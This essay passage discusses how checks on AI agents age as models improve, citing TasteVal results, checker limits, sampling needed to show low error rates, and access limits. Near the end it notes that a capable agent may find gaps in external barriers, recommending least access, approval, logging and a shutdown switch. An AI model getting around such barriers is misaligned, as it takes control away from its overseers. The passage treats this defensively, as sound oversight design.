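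Models do much better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight difficult problems in AI research and let them design experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. Another agent wrote the code, so the test measured the choice of experiments and not programming skill. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems, and their best attempt at each became the standard. To reach the same score, the experts used an estimated 2.3 times as much computation for their experiments as Opus 5.5 did (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

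Leading models' performance at this has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by the computation they save. Their performance doubles only about every 15 months when measured by final scores, with no sign of a recent acceleration.

The two tests used different models and problems, but their results are easy to reconcile. In TasteVal, a model can try another idea when an experiment fails. In TASTE, it has to predict what experts will value without any feedback. Checkers will therefore probably improve faster at testing software than at judging research plans or the quality of a design. A checker may also be unable to perceive the work it is judging. The checker of the music production program was a poor judge of the music because it could not hear.

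If workers improve faster than checkers in some field, replacing the checker's model won't help much. It may be better for the owner to turn part of the judgement into something a checker can test. Anthropic's engineer did this by asking whether a website followed particular design principles instead of whether it was beautiful. The owner can also leave the judgement to people, who can at least concentrate on questions no test can settle.

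### How different checks age

Some checks exist because a model lacks an ability. Reminding a coding agent to run its tests is useful only while it forgets to. The argument from the bitter lesson applies fully to these checks and to helpful structure such as sprints. Owners should expect to remove them. To find out when, they can remove one check at a time whenever they adopt a new model, and compare how it does on some tasks with and without that check.

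Other checks move into the model. In 2024, developers often used one model call to make a plan, another to carry out each step and a third to review progress. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* points out that a single model can now do all of this as it works. Strong reasoning models also check their own solutions without being asked, which may be why Lu and colleagues found that these models gain little from a further self-check. The checking still happens, and the owner still pays for the tokens, but it no longer needs a separate agent. However, a model that checks itself keeps its own misconceptions, so an independent check can remain useful even after the model has learned to catch its slips.

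The argument that better models won't need checking is weakest for checks that give other people grounds to rely on a result. If a tax inspector can't tell how good a model is, they have no more reason to believe its expense report when the model improves. Mathematicians face a similar problem with AI proofs. A model that could solve long-standing open problems still made the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts. As models do more work that few people can judge, other people may need these checks more often.

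As a model improves, showing how reliable it is also takes more checking. The finance office needed a sample of 299 correct rows to show that the error rate was below 1%, but it would need almost 30,000 to show that the rate was below 0.01%. When the developer releases a new version, the office has to collect new evidence, although it may reasonably expect the new version to be at least as good.

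Hardly anyone checks a calculator's sums by hand, because calculators have done the same job in the same way for decades and there is plenty of evidence that they work. An office could eventually rely on an AI model in much the same way if it kept using that model for one kind of receipt, but not if it switched to every new model and kept giving it new tasks.

Limits on what an agent may do also stay useful for longer than checks on its skill. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* argues that good behaviour has to come mainly from training, because a capable agent will eventually find a gap in any external barrier. It also recommends that companies give working agents as little access as possible, require approval for important changes, log every action and keep a way to switch the agent off. These positions are compatible, because a barrier that an agent might get around is still worth keeping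 as long as the owner doesn't rely on it alone.

One check can serve several of these purposes, so it can still be useful after the original reason for adding it is gone. The script that adds up the expense report may never find another mistake, because the model has become good at arithmetic. An engineer who counts only the errors it catches would delete it, even though it takes almost no compute to run and the inspector may ask to see its output.
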